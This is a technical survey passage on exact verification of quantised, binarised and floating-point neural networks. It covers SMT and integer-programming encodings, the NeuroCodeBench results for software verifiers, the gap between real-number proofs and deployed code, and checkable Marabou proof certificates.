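Giacobbe and colleagues developed the first complete verification method for networks quantised to several bits. They write the network as a formula over bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. An SMT solver can add, multiply, shift and compare bit vectors exactly as a processor does.

Take a neuron with weights 0.75 and −0.5 and a bias of 0.25. Quantised networks usually cap the ReLU, here at 2. With two fractional bits, these four numbers become 3, −2, 1 and 8, and the neuron becomes

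s = 3x₁ − 2x₂,

t = (s ≫ 2) + 1,

y = 0 if t < 0, 8 if t > 8, and t otherwise.

Multiplying two numbers that each have two fractional bits gives a product with four, so "≫ 2" drops the last two bits. This divides s by 4 and rounds down. The paper describes the step as rounding towards zero, which can give a different result when s is negative. If the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, then x₁ = 6, x₂ = 2 and s = 14. Dividing by 4 gives 3.5, which rounds down to 3, so t and y are both 4, which stands for 1. The real-number neuron would output 1.125. If the inputs are 3 and 0, then t = 10, and the cap reduces y to 8, which stands for 2.

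The bit vectors must be long enough to prevent overflow. The product of two B-bit numbers can need 2B bits, and adding k products can need another log₂ k bits, rounded up. A neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers can therefore need 26 bits.

To solve such a formula exactly, the solver typically turns every bit into a true-or-false variable and every operation into a circuit of logic gates, then passes the result to a SAT solver. Linear programming, which Reluplex relies on, is of little use here because a rounded ReLU is a step function with a step for every output value, while an ordinary ReLU has only two linear pieces.

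Small changes to the encoding can greatly affect solver speed. In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), negative numbers slowed the solver Bitwuzla considerably, so the encoding multiplies only non-negative numbers and handles the negative terms with a single subtraction.

### From hours to seconds

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their method on an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and 106 other neurons. They checked robustness for 300 images, allowing each pixel to change by one or two grey levels out of 256, with a limit of 16 hours per query. Of the four solvers they tried, only Boolector could handle even the 6-bit network.

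The order of additions in the formula was crucial. A processor adds a neuron's weighted inputs one after another, but the researchers split each sum into two halves, split those again, and so on. This gives the same result with much shorter chains of additions.

The table shows the median time per query for both orders. The last column shows how often Reluplex's verdict on the real-number network was wrong for the quantised network, among the 244 images for which every method finished.

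| Bits | One after another | Split into halves | Wrong real-number verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 h 25 min | 18 min | 28.3% |
| 7 | Timed out | 1 h 29 min | 8.2% |
| 8 | Timed out | 3 h 41 min | 3.3% |
| 9 | Timed out | 5 h 34 min | 0.8% |
| 10 | Timed out | 8 h 58 min | 0.8% |

The 28% is less alarming than it looks because ordinary testing would probably have exposed most of these failures. The 6-bit network misclassified 27% of the unchanged images, compared with 5% for the floating-point network. At 10 bits, the real-number verdict was wrong for only two images, but identifying them required the exact check, which took about nine hours of solving per image.

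Counterexamples did not always carry over either. Even at 10 bits, a fifth of the adversarial examples that Reluplex found for the real-number network did not work on the quantised one.

The method also works for properties that compare two runs of a network. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed the largest possible difference between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. The difference was 22 points when the network was quantized to 6 bits and 15 points at 10 bits, although the average prediction error hardly changed.

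On a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons, the solver proved robustness with 6 bits for 99% of the images tested, but every query timed out with 7 or more bits.

Henzinger and colleagues then made the encoding much faster, in part with abstract interpretation. Before calling the solver, they compute an interval for every neuron, using the network's exact integer arithmetic. If the intervals show that t in the neuron above always lies between 1 and 7, the formula can omit the cases for 0 and 8 and use y = t. The intervals also show how many bits each variable needs. A third technique reuses multiplications. If a formula already contains 3x, shifting 3x one place to the left gives 6x.

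They tested this on a 6-bit MNIST classifier with 52,650 parameters and the same layer sizes as the 2020 network. The results in both columns of the table come from the same SAT solver.

| Largest change per pixel | Solved with the 2020 encoding | Solved with the 2021 encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 99 | 99 of 99 |
| 2 | 20 of 99 | 94 of 99 |
| 3 | 2 of 96 | 71 of 96 |
| 4 | 1 of 97 | 54 of 97 |

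On Fashion-MNIST, a data set of clothing images, the number of solved queries rose from 52 to 194 out of 264.

The median time for a solved MNIST query fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. The paper claims a speedup of more than three orders of magnitude by comparing against an older SAT solver, whose median was 8,803 seconds. Both factors may understate the improvement, because the medians leave out timeouts and the new encoding solved many harder queries.

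Almost all of the improvement came from the interval analysis and from using its intervals to remove cases from the activation functions. Without the interval analysis, the number of solved MNIST queries fell from 318 to 107, and without the simplified activation functions it fell to 88. Turning off either of the other two techniques reduced the number by at most three.

But bit-precise solving still handles much smaller networks than real-number verification does. The VGG16 network in the 2026 competition has about 2,600 times as many parameters as this classifier, although some of its specifications allow only one pixel to change.

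### Does quantisation make the problem harder in theory?

Henzinger and colleagues also offered a theoretical explanation for this gap. They proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification is a bit-vector formula, which can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is strictly larger. For real-number ReLU networks with linear specifications, the problem is only NP-complete.

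The proof depends on extremely wide numbers. The input gives the bit width as an ordinary number, so a width of a million takes only seven digits to write. A number with 2ᵏ bits can hold the truth table of a formula with k variables, and a bitwise operation works on every row at once.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) proves that deciding whether an already quantised network violates its specification is NP-complete, even when the specification is a bit-vector formula. A counterexample serves as short evidence for a "yes" answer. The problem becomes PSPACE-hard only when the bit width is a separate input and the specification is a bit-vector formula. With linear specifications, it is NP-complete whether or not the bit width is a separate input.

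The 2021 theorem therefore does not explain why 6-bit networks take so long to verify. The large multiplication circuits and the staircase-shaped activation functions are more likely reasons.

### The framework of Sena, Cordeiro and colleagues

Sena and colleagues treat a quantised network as a piece of software. They call their method a "symbolic verification framework", a term that few other papers on neural networks use. It combines software model checking, which searches a program's possible states for violations, with SMT solving:

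1. Convert the trained network to C code, and replace each arithmetic operation with a function that reproduces fixed-point arithmetic at a chosen precision.
2. Replace smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, with lookup tables.
3. Add an "assume" statement for the precondition and an "assert" statement for the postcondition.
4. Use the code analyser Frama-C to compute an interval for every variable, and add these intervals as further assumptions.
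5. Run the model checker ESBMC, which turns the program into a formula and passes it to an SMT solver.

Step 4, abstract interpretation, made proofs up to 100 times faster but did not speed up the search for counterexamples.

The lookup tables let the framework handle functions, such as the sigmoid, that most solvers for ReLU networks cannot. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so a table with 1,001 entries between −20 and 20 keeps the error within 0.01. However, the proof then applies to a network that uses the table rather than the exact sigmoid. In one test, a coarse table led to a counterexample that disappeared with a finer table.

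Two of the test networks were tiny. One classified iris flowers from four measurements, and the other recognised vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. Sena and colleagues checked them at every precision up to 32 bits. One iris property held with 6 bits, failed with 7, held with 8, failed with 9 to 11, and held from 12 bits on.

All the iris properties held with 6 bits, but that doesn't justify using so few. The network needs all six for the sign and the whole-number part, so an input scaled to lie between 0 and 1 can only be 0 or 1. A network this coarse may be robust only because it hardly reacts to its inputs.

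The framework also proved property 1 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks, while Marabou timed out on 13. But the comparison favours the framework, because Marabou had to cover every real number in the input ranges. The framework used 32-bit numbers with 28 bits for the sign and whole-number part and only four for the fraction. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, as elsewhere in the paper, each can take only 17 values in this format. The five inputs then have about 1.4 million combinations, few enough to test one by one.

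### Binarised neurons as counting constraints

In a binarised network, every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1. Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues were among the first to verify such networks with a SAT solver, in *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (2017).

Consider a neuron with weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −1. Its output y is 1 exactly when

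x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 ≥ 0.

Adding 2 to both sides gives

x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃ ≥ 2.

So the neuron is equivalent to a counting constraint, where y is true exactly when at least two of three conditions hold: x₁ is true, x₂ is false, and x₃ is true.

Most SAT solvers only accept clauses. Six clauses are enough for this neuron, including "y is false, or x₁ is true, or x₃ is true". But for a neuron that needs at least 50 of 100 conditions, the same approach would take about 10²⁹ clauses in each direction. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) avoids this with extra variables that describe a sorting circuit. The circuit puts all the true values first, so at least 50 are true exactly when the 50th output is true. The resulting formulas can still reach millions of variables and clauses for networks with only a few hundred neurons, according to Yang, Tan and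 colleagues in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025).

A solver can avoid the clauses by handling counting constraints directly, as in Jia and Rinard's *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020). CryptoMiniSat-BNN, built by Yang, Tan and colleagues, tracks how many of each neuron's conditions are true and how many are undecided. Suppose y is false and x₃ is true in the example. One condition already holds, so neither of the others can, and the solver immediately sets x₁ to false and x₂ to true.

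Of the 960 robustness queries in a benchmark, 125 had no counterexample. CryptoMiniSat-BNN proved all 125 within 500 seconds each, while CaDiCaL, a leading SAT solver that used the clause encoding, proved 77.

The other 835 queries had counterexamples, but a yes-or-no answer gives little information about how fragile these networks are. Yang, Tan and colleagues also estimate the number of counterexamples. Their program adds random constraints, each removing about half of the counterexamples, until few enough remain to list. If n remain after m constraints, the estimate is n × 2ᵐ. With the settings they used, the estimate is within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with at least 80% probability. The program produced certified estimates for 86% of the queries, compared with 4% for the clause encoding.

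Binarised networks are uncommon in practice, as Henzinger and colleagues point out, so these advances do not help with most deployed networks.

### Integer programming and error bounds

Integer programming is another exact method for networks with several bits. It works with whole numbers instead of individual bits. In the neuron with two fractional bits, for instance, rounding s/4 down to r is the same as requiring r to be an integer with

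4r ≤ s ≤ 4r + 3.

The ReLU and its cap can be modeled with 0-or-1 variables, as in the Gurobi encoding. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) developed a verifier that uses this approach in *QVIP*. However, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, observe that exact methods based on integer programming and SMT solving both scale poorly.

They use abstract interpretation instead, to bound how far a quantised network's output can be from the original's. With such a bound, a proof about the original network over the real numbers can also apply to the quantised one. In the network with halved inputs, the original output is 0 and rounding changes it by at most one step, which is 1/16 with four fractional bits. The quantised output therefore stays below 0.1.

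Debbas and colleagues compute the bound by passing one zonotope through the original network and another through the quantised one, then subtracting the results. They treat rounding and capping as a single operation, which needs one new noise symbol per neuron instead of two. If a neuron's range lies between zero and the cap, for example, the rounded value is within half a step of the exact one.

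They compared this method with the approximate stage of an earlier tool, QEBVerif, on ACAS Xu networks. For the two smallest input regions, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds 70–85% narrower on average and took 65–80% less time. QEBVerif gave narrower bounds for larger regions. Plain zonotopes were about 300 times faster than QEBVerif, with looser but still usable bounds.

Some questions still require modeling individual bits. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) deals with attackers who change single bits in a network. For example, flipping the first bit of the 4-bit weight 0011 changes it from 3 to −5.

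### Low-precision floating-point formats

Manino and colleagues note that newer AI hardware also uses short floating-point formats, such as the 16-bit bfloat16 and the 8-bit FP8. These are harder to model than integers because floating-point addition can round at every step. The result may therefore depend on the order of the additions, and an exact verifier has to follow the order the hardware uses. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows, which is why Giacobbe and colleagues could rearrange their sums.

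*An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) provides such a model for three generations of tensor cores, the matrix-multiplication units in Nvidia's graphics processors. It covers only the arithmetic of matrix multiplication, one building block of a network, and notes that SMT reasoning about floating-point numbers has historically scaled poorly.

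## Neural network code checked by software verifiers

PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main neural network libraries, use 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. Proofs that assume real-number arithmetic therefore apply to a slightly different function from the one that runs. This difference is called the implementation gap. One way to close it is to check the network's code, typically written in C, with verifiers built for ordinary software.

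Small numerical errors in other software have caused disasters. Manino and colleagues cite the loss of a $370 million rocket in flight and a faulty air-defence missile that led to the deaths of military personnel.

### Where the program departs from the mathematics

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation in binary. A 32-bit number has 24 significant bits and an exponent, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Just above 1, the gap is about 0.0000001. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, it is 2, so the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Under IEEE 754, the usual standard, a computer rounds the exact result of each operation to the nearest available number. If two are equally near, it picks the one whose last bit is 0.

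As a result, the order of additions can change a sum:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0,

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

In the first line, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴ and the 1 disappears.

A neuron with 784 inputs adds up 784 products, and neither its trained weights nor the ONNX file format specifies the order of addition. Cordeiro and colleagues note that the ONNX documentation describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition, and refers readers to libraries such as PyTorch for details of other operations. A working group has started on a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

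Libraries also use different algorithms for the same layer. For example, some compute convolutions with Fourier transforms, which round at different points than a direct sum does. On parallel hardware, the order of operations can change between runs. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of floating-point networks, attributes such variation to the scheduling of parallel work and to software that merges several operations into one.

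Mathematical functions such as the exponential are another source of differences. IEEE 754 requires correct rounding for any of these functions that a language provides, but the C99 standard leaves their accuracy to each implementation. The same C program can therefore give different results with two maths libraries. Some software also replaces extremely small numbers with zero to save time. Murray (2026) found in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that TensorFlow does this with 32-bit numbers and offers no supported way to turn it off.

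The example network d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) does not have these problems. For any x, one ReLU outputs 0 and the other outputs |x|, so every partial sum is 0, x or −x, regardless of the order in which the program adds the terms. No step needs rounding, and the output is exactly 0.

### SoftSign, step by step

Other functions lose basic properties when a computer rounds. SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), is a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid. Over the real numbers it never decreases, but Manino and colleagues give two 32-bit inputs for which it does:

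| Input | Output in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286102294921875 | 0.937499940395355224609375 |

The numbers the computer can represent are 2⁻²⁰ apart between 8 and 16, and 2⁻¹⁹ apart between 16 and 32. The second input is 15 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰. Adding 1 gives 16 + 3 × 2⁻²⁰, which is halfway between two representable numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16 + 4 × 2⁻²⁰. The numerator is now 3 × 2⁻²⁰ larger than for the first input, but the denominator is 4 × 2⁻²⁰ larger, so the quotient falls.

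With rounding, the output falls by about 0.00000006 instead of rising by about 0.00000001. A change this small would rarely alter a classifier's answer, but errors can grow as they pass through later layers. A verifier has to model the whole program to find out whether they do.

### From C code to a formula

The benchmark's test for SoftSign is a short C program. It takes two arbitrary 32-bit numbers, excludes special values such as infinity, and asserts that the larger input never gives the smaller output. A bounded model checker, such as CBMC or ESBMC, converts a program like this into a formula:

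1. It unrolls every loop into a sequence of repeated steps, up to a fixed limit. Loops in network code usually have a known length, so the limit can cover them completely.
2. It runs the program on symbols and gives a variable a new name each time its value changes. The program becomes a list of equations.
3. It adds the preconditions and the negation of the assertion.
4. It passes the result to an SMT solver.

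Writing ⊕ and ⊘ for addition and division with rounding, the formula for SoftSign is

a₁ = |x₁| ⊕ 1, y₁ = x₁ ⊘ a₁,

a₂ = |x₂| ⊕ 1, y₂ = x₂ ⊘ a₂,

x₂ ≥ x₁ and y₂ < y₁.

These constraints have no solution in exact arithmetic, but the two inputs in the table satisfy them under 32-bit rounding, so the verifier reports those inputs as a counterexample.

Verifiers that use symbolic execution explore one path through the program at a time, and a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ paths. A bounded model checker puts both cases of every ReLU into one formula, and the solver searches over their combinations.

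Each rounded operation in the equations expands into a large circuit. Alsmann and colleagues explain why floating-point numbers are harder here than the fixed-point numbers of integer networks. In fixed-point addition, each bit of the result depends only on the two bits in the same position and a carry. Floating-point addition must first shift one number until the exponents match, and the size of the shift depends on the numbers, so the formula has to allow for every possible shift.

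### A benchmark with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test how well software verifiers handle neural network code. It contains 912 C programs in nine categories, from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Of the 912 specifications, 450 are true and 462 are false.

They used several methods to establish the correct answers. For networks that approximate a polynomial of one variable, they tried every 32-bit input between −2 and 3, found the largest error, and set error limits above and below it. For networks built from logical formulas, they started with the contradiction "p and not p" and repeatedly replaced a clause c with the two clauses "c or q" and "c or not q". This makes the formula larger but keeps it unsatisfiable, so the specification of the resulting network must be true.

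Two of the benchmark's categories come from VNN-COMP, and translating them into C gave a small measurement of the implementation gap. Real-number verifiers had refuted 208 of the specifications, but the counterexamples for two no longer worked in C, and the researchers removed both specifications. They had no similar check for the 125 specifications the verifiers had proved, so those answers still depend on real-number proofs.

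They then ran eight software verifiers, allowing each 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong "proved" | Wrong "broken" | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
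| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

ESBMC has the best record among the tools that made no mistakes. All the researchers help develop it, although they say they made no changes to it for the study.

Most of the errors were false alarms. CBMC often assumes that a mathematical function can return any number, or any number in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for a cosine. Like the sets in abstract interpretation, this assumption allows values the program can never produce, but CBMC reports a counterexample where it should answer "unknown". The assumption does not explain 24 of the errors, which were on networks that were built from logical formulas and contain only ReLUs. When the researchers ran those networks on CBMC's supposed counterexamples, the outputs met the specification.

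PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous because it reported false specifications as proved. Nearly all the wrong answers in the study came within the first few seconds.

The categories show how quickly the tools reach their limits. The percentages are averages over the eight verifiers.

| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
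| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Networks with limited sensitivity | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Polynomial approximations | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted inputs | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (VNN-COMP) | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density (VNN-COMP) | 35 | 0% | 0% |

Among the networks built from logical formulas, ESBMC solved all 12 with five variables, four of the 12 with eight variables, and none of the 72 larger ones. Only CBMC solved any of the reinforcement-learning programs, and it solved 80 of 296. The networks in these programs have only 64 to 256 neurons per layer. α,β-CROWN can prove properties of networks with millions of parameters, but only over the real numbers.

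### The effect of supplying the maths functions

Manino and colleagues concluded that adding the missing definitions, which should help if their absence causes false alarms, brought no visible improvement overall. Of the 912 programs, 180 use C's standard maths functions, and the researchers gave the verifiers complete C code for nearly all of these functions from two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH.

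With MUSL, the eight verifiers' total wrong answers fell from 225 to 95, and their correct answers fell from 793 to 716. CBMC's errors dropped from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the library code also gives the verifiers more to analyse. ESBMC solved 15 fewer programs and made three errors, PeSCo's errors rose from 10 to 45, and 2LS, DIVINE and UAutomizer stopped giving any answers.

### Progress since 2018

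The researchers also ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on the benchmark. The 2018 version gave 110 correct answers and 83 wrong ones. By 2023 this had risen to 436 correct and 295 wrong. However, much of the apparent progress came from a bug in an unrelated algorithm, which made ESBMC declare too many programs safe. The bug went unnoticed until the researchers released the first version of NeuroCodeBench.

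That version joined the tasks of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, for the 2024 edition. Developers could look at the tasks in advance, and many fixed their tools. ESBMC's wrong answers fell to zero, and it gave 162 correct ones. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no wrong ones. The 2026 version is more reliable than the 2018 version but solves about as many programs.

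Floating-point code remains difficult for these tools in general. In SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026), a version of ESBMC had the best score in the category for floating-point programs, with 1,009 out of 2,371 points. CBMC scored −785 because the competition deducts points for wrong answers.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Software verifiers handle only small networks, and even a careful real-number proof may not cover the running program. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's real-number output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed program can produce. They proved in 2025 that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

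PyRAT, for example, is designed for theoretical soundness. Lemesle and colleagues make it round its bounds outwards, which accounts for rounding in the verifier but not in the deployed network.

The three-number sum shows that a verifier's bound can be sound for real arithmetic but not for the deployed program. If a verifier computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1, it gets the interval from 1 to 1, which correctly bounds the real sum. If the deployed program computes (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴, it returns 0, which is outside the interval.

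A verifier that uses plain intervals can account for rounding error by calculating in the same order and precision as the program. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, the program's result stays between them. But plain intervals are usually too loose to prove much. Symbolic intervals and zonotopes get tighter bounds by cancelling terms, which can leave out rounding errors that the program makes. For example, they simplify x + 1 − x to 1 for every x, but a single-precision program that calculates from left to right returns 0 at x = 2²⁴.

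Parallel hardware may also perform additions in no fixed order. Ten numbers can be added in about 34 million ways, even if a + b and b + a count as the same. Szász and colleagues argue that this makes practical soundness much harder to compute. They confirmed their theorem on networks built for the purpose, where every verifier they tested gave guarantees that failed in deployment.

The danger appears to be smaller for ordinary networks. Murray tested a certifier that does its own calculations exactly but assumes the network does too. On three normally trained image classifiers, a search found false certificates, but only for changes totaling less than about 0.000002. Murray found no ordinary images that would refute a certificate at the usual distances, from 0.141 to 0.3, though the search was not exhaustive. The certificates may well be right in these cases, but the certifier cannot establish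 this because it never examines the size of the rounding errors.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

Murray's own method adds the missing check. It starts from a robustness test based on the margin between the winning class's score and another class's score. A Lipschitz constant L limits how much this margin can change per unit of distance between two inputs. If the margin at x is greater than L × ε, it stays positive for every input within distance ε of x.

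A floating-point network has no useful constant of this kind, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the constant for the real-number network and limits the rounding errors separately. The argument has three steps:

1. The real margin at x is at least the computed margin minus an error bound E₁.
2. The real margin at any input x′ within distance ε is smaller by at most L × ε.
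3. The computed margin at x′ is smaller again by at most an error bound E₂, which holds for every x′ in the region.

The deployed network is therefore robust if the computed margin at x is greater than

L × ε + E₁ + E₂

for every competing class. Debbas and colleagues' error bounds serve a similar purpose for quantised networks.

The error bounds come from following the network layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives, and it adds new error of its own. For a neuron with n inputs, the new error in the weighted sum is at most

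(1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the total size of its products, plus a minute constant. For 32-bit numbers, u is 2⁻²⁴. This bound holds for every order of addition, so the method does not need to know which order the hardware uses.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify as robust. The last column shows the percentage when the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic before deployment and measures how far the two runs differ.

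| Test set | Real arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photos) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes (characters) | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

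CIFAR-10 loses the most because its colour photos have many more input values, which makes the rounding bounds large compared with the small changes that the specification allows. Its network is not the cause, since the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same hidden layers.

Certifying an input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray also compared the method with a version of DeepPoly that allows for rounding. In real arithmetic on CIFAR-10, DeepPoly verifies 41.26% of the images as both robust and correctly classified, compared with 35.95% for Murray's method. In 32-bit arithmetic, DeepPoly's result drops to 3.00% and Murray's to 27.52%. The setup favoured DeepPoly, because it counted only part of the rounding and used a smaller region around each image. DeepPoly adds an error term for each product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the layers.

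Murray's guarantee assumes that the hardware rounds each operation separately to the nearest number and that activation functions do not round at all, which allows ReLU but excludes the sigmoid. The theory does not cover merged operations or routines designed for particular chips. A proof checker has verified the main theory, but Murray derived by hand the slightly larger error terms needed for hardware that replaces tiny numbers with zero. The program that issues the certificates is unverified Python code.

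The method also fails at low precision. For a neuron with 784 inputs, the factor (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 is about 0.005% with 32-bit numbers but 47% with 16-bit ones. Murray's certifier could not certify any inputs in 16-bit arithmetic.

Integer programming can also account for rounding. Murray describes a 2024 tool called FMIPVerify, which encloses the floating-point calculations in intervals of real numbers and searches the resulting constraints. Such an encoding must assume a number format and a rounding rule, and it grows with the number of operations. FMIPVerify's developers tested it on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

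### Making the deployed program easier to verify

Developers can also change the program instead of the proof, for example by running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where integer additions give the same result in any order. Mistry, Saha and Biswas use integer programming to model such networks exactly as they run on integer-only processors in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*. Such a proof assumes that no sum overflows and that the processor rounds and caps values as the model does. The method also has the scaling problems of other bit-precise methods.

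Another option is to keep floating-point numbers but fix the order of operations. On a microcontroller this can be fairly simple, because the network is small and its C code can list the operations one after another. The proof then depends on the compiler keeping that order and on the maths library being the one the verifier modelled.

Reproducibility is harder to achieve on large parallel systems. *TAO* mentions libraries whose operations always give reproducible results, and a training method that records rounding decisions so that another graphics processor can repeat them exactly. Both reduce speed and require engineering effort. Reproducibility alone proves nothing about a network's behaviour. A verifier still has to model the chosen order of operations, and the software verifiers that can do so rarely handle more than one layer.

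## Verdicts that come with a checkable proof

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting a "proved" verdict usually means trusting a large program that rounds its arithmetic and may contain bugs. Some verifiers therefore supply a proof with each such verdict that a much simpler program can check. Researchers have also tried to prove the verifier itself correct.

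### Tests with known answers

Kaulen and colleagues list two competition benchmarks as verifier tests, which use problems with known answers to catch faulty verifiers. SAT ReLU, built from 3-SAT problems, has networks with at most 35,000 parameters. SoundnessBench has networks with about 1.7 million parameters and 12,000 inputs. The SoundnessBench networks were trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks fail to find, so the organisers can recognise a wrong "proved" even if no tool finds a counterexample.

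A benchmark of this kind caught eight of NeuralSAT's errors in 2026, but a verifier that passes may still be wrong about other networks.

### How rounding can produce a false proof

A solver can also give a wrong answer even if its code has no bugs. Suppose it has to decide whether z can equal x + y when x is at least 0.1, y is at least 0.2 and z is at most 0.3. The correct answer is yes, because x = 0.1, y = 0.2 and z = 0.3 meet all the conditions.

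To look for a contradiction, the solver might compute the largest possible value of z − x − y. If this were negative, z could never equal x + y. The exact value is 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, so there is no contradiction. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, the result is about −3 × 10⁻¹⁷. A solver that treated any negative result as a contradiction would wrongly rule out this case and could miss a counterexample.

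### Contradictions as weighted sums

Marabou can record its search as a proof tree. Each branching point is a case split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a list of weights that shows why its case is impossible.

At a leaf, the solver has reached a contradiction using only linear constraints. These are a set of equations, each with 0 on the right-hand side, and a lower and upper limit for every variable. If the checker multiplies each equation by its weight and adds them all up, it gets a single equation:

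c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

The left side is largest when every variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every variable with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. If this largest value is below 0, the equation cannot hold, so the case is impossible. The Farkas lemma, a standard theorem about linear constraints, guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution. Marabou gets the weights from the simplex method, and the checker only has to multiply, add and compare.

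Weighted sums cannot express what a ReLU does, so Marabou also records lemmas. It has eight such rules for ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's input is at most 0, so is its output. Each lemma needs its own list of weights to prove the limit it starts from.

### A complete certificate

The example network d(x) = x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has a short certificate. The query asks whether d can be at least 0.1 for x between −1 and 1. As before, b₁ and b₂ are the inputs of the two ReLUs, and f₁ and f₂ are their outputs. Marabou adds a variable a for each ReLU, equal to its output minus its input. This difference is never negative, and it is 0 when the ReLU is active. The equations are

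E₁: x − b₁ = 0,

E₂: −x − b₂ = 0,

E₃: x − f₁ + f₂ − d = 0,

E₄: f₁ − b₁ − a₁ = 0,

E₅: f₂ − b₂ − a₂ = 0.

The limits include f₁, f₂, a₁ and a₂ ≥ 0, and d ≥ 0.1. The proof splits on the first ReLU.

**First ReLU active (b₁ ≥ 0).** Adding E₁ and E₂ gives −b₁ − b₂ = 0, so b₂ is at most 0. By the ReLU rule, f₂ is also at most 0. The leaf then uses the sum −E₁ + E₃ + E₄, which simplifies to

f₂ − d − a₁ = 0.

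The left side is at most 0 − 0.1 − 0 = −0.1, which is a contradiction.

**First ReLU inactive (b₁ ≤ 0).** The sum of E₁ and E₂ now shows that b₂ is at least 0. The second ReLU is therefore active, and a₂ is at most 0. The leaf uses the sum E₂ + E₃ − E₅, which simplifies to

a₂ − f₁ − d = 0.

Again, the left side is at most 0 − 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The stored proof consists of the split, the two lemmas and four lists of weights. Both lemmas use the weights (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and the leaves use (−1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0, −1). The checker confirms that the split covers both states of the ReLU, then recalculates the four sums.

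### A checker with its own proofs

Marabou's original proof checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers, so it can make rounding errors too. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) presented a replacement called Imarabou. They wrote it in Imandra, both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could prove theorems about the same code that runs. Imandra also uses exact arithmetic. They chose to verify a checker because they considered verifying Marabou itself close to infeasible.

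The main theorem states that if a leaf's weights pass the check, its linear constraints have no solution. This is the easy half of the Farkas lemma. Any solution would make the weighted sum 0, which is impossible when the sum's largest value is negative. The checker does not need the other half, which says that suitable weights exist whenever the constraints have no solution, because if Marabou fails to find them, the user just has no proof.

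Desmartin and colleagues also proved that the two branches of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that all eight ReLU rules are valid. The overall theorem is that a query has no solution whenever the checker accepts its proof tree, and they left its proof for later work.

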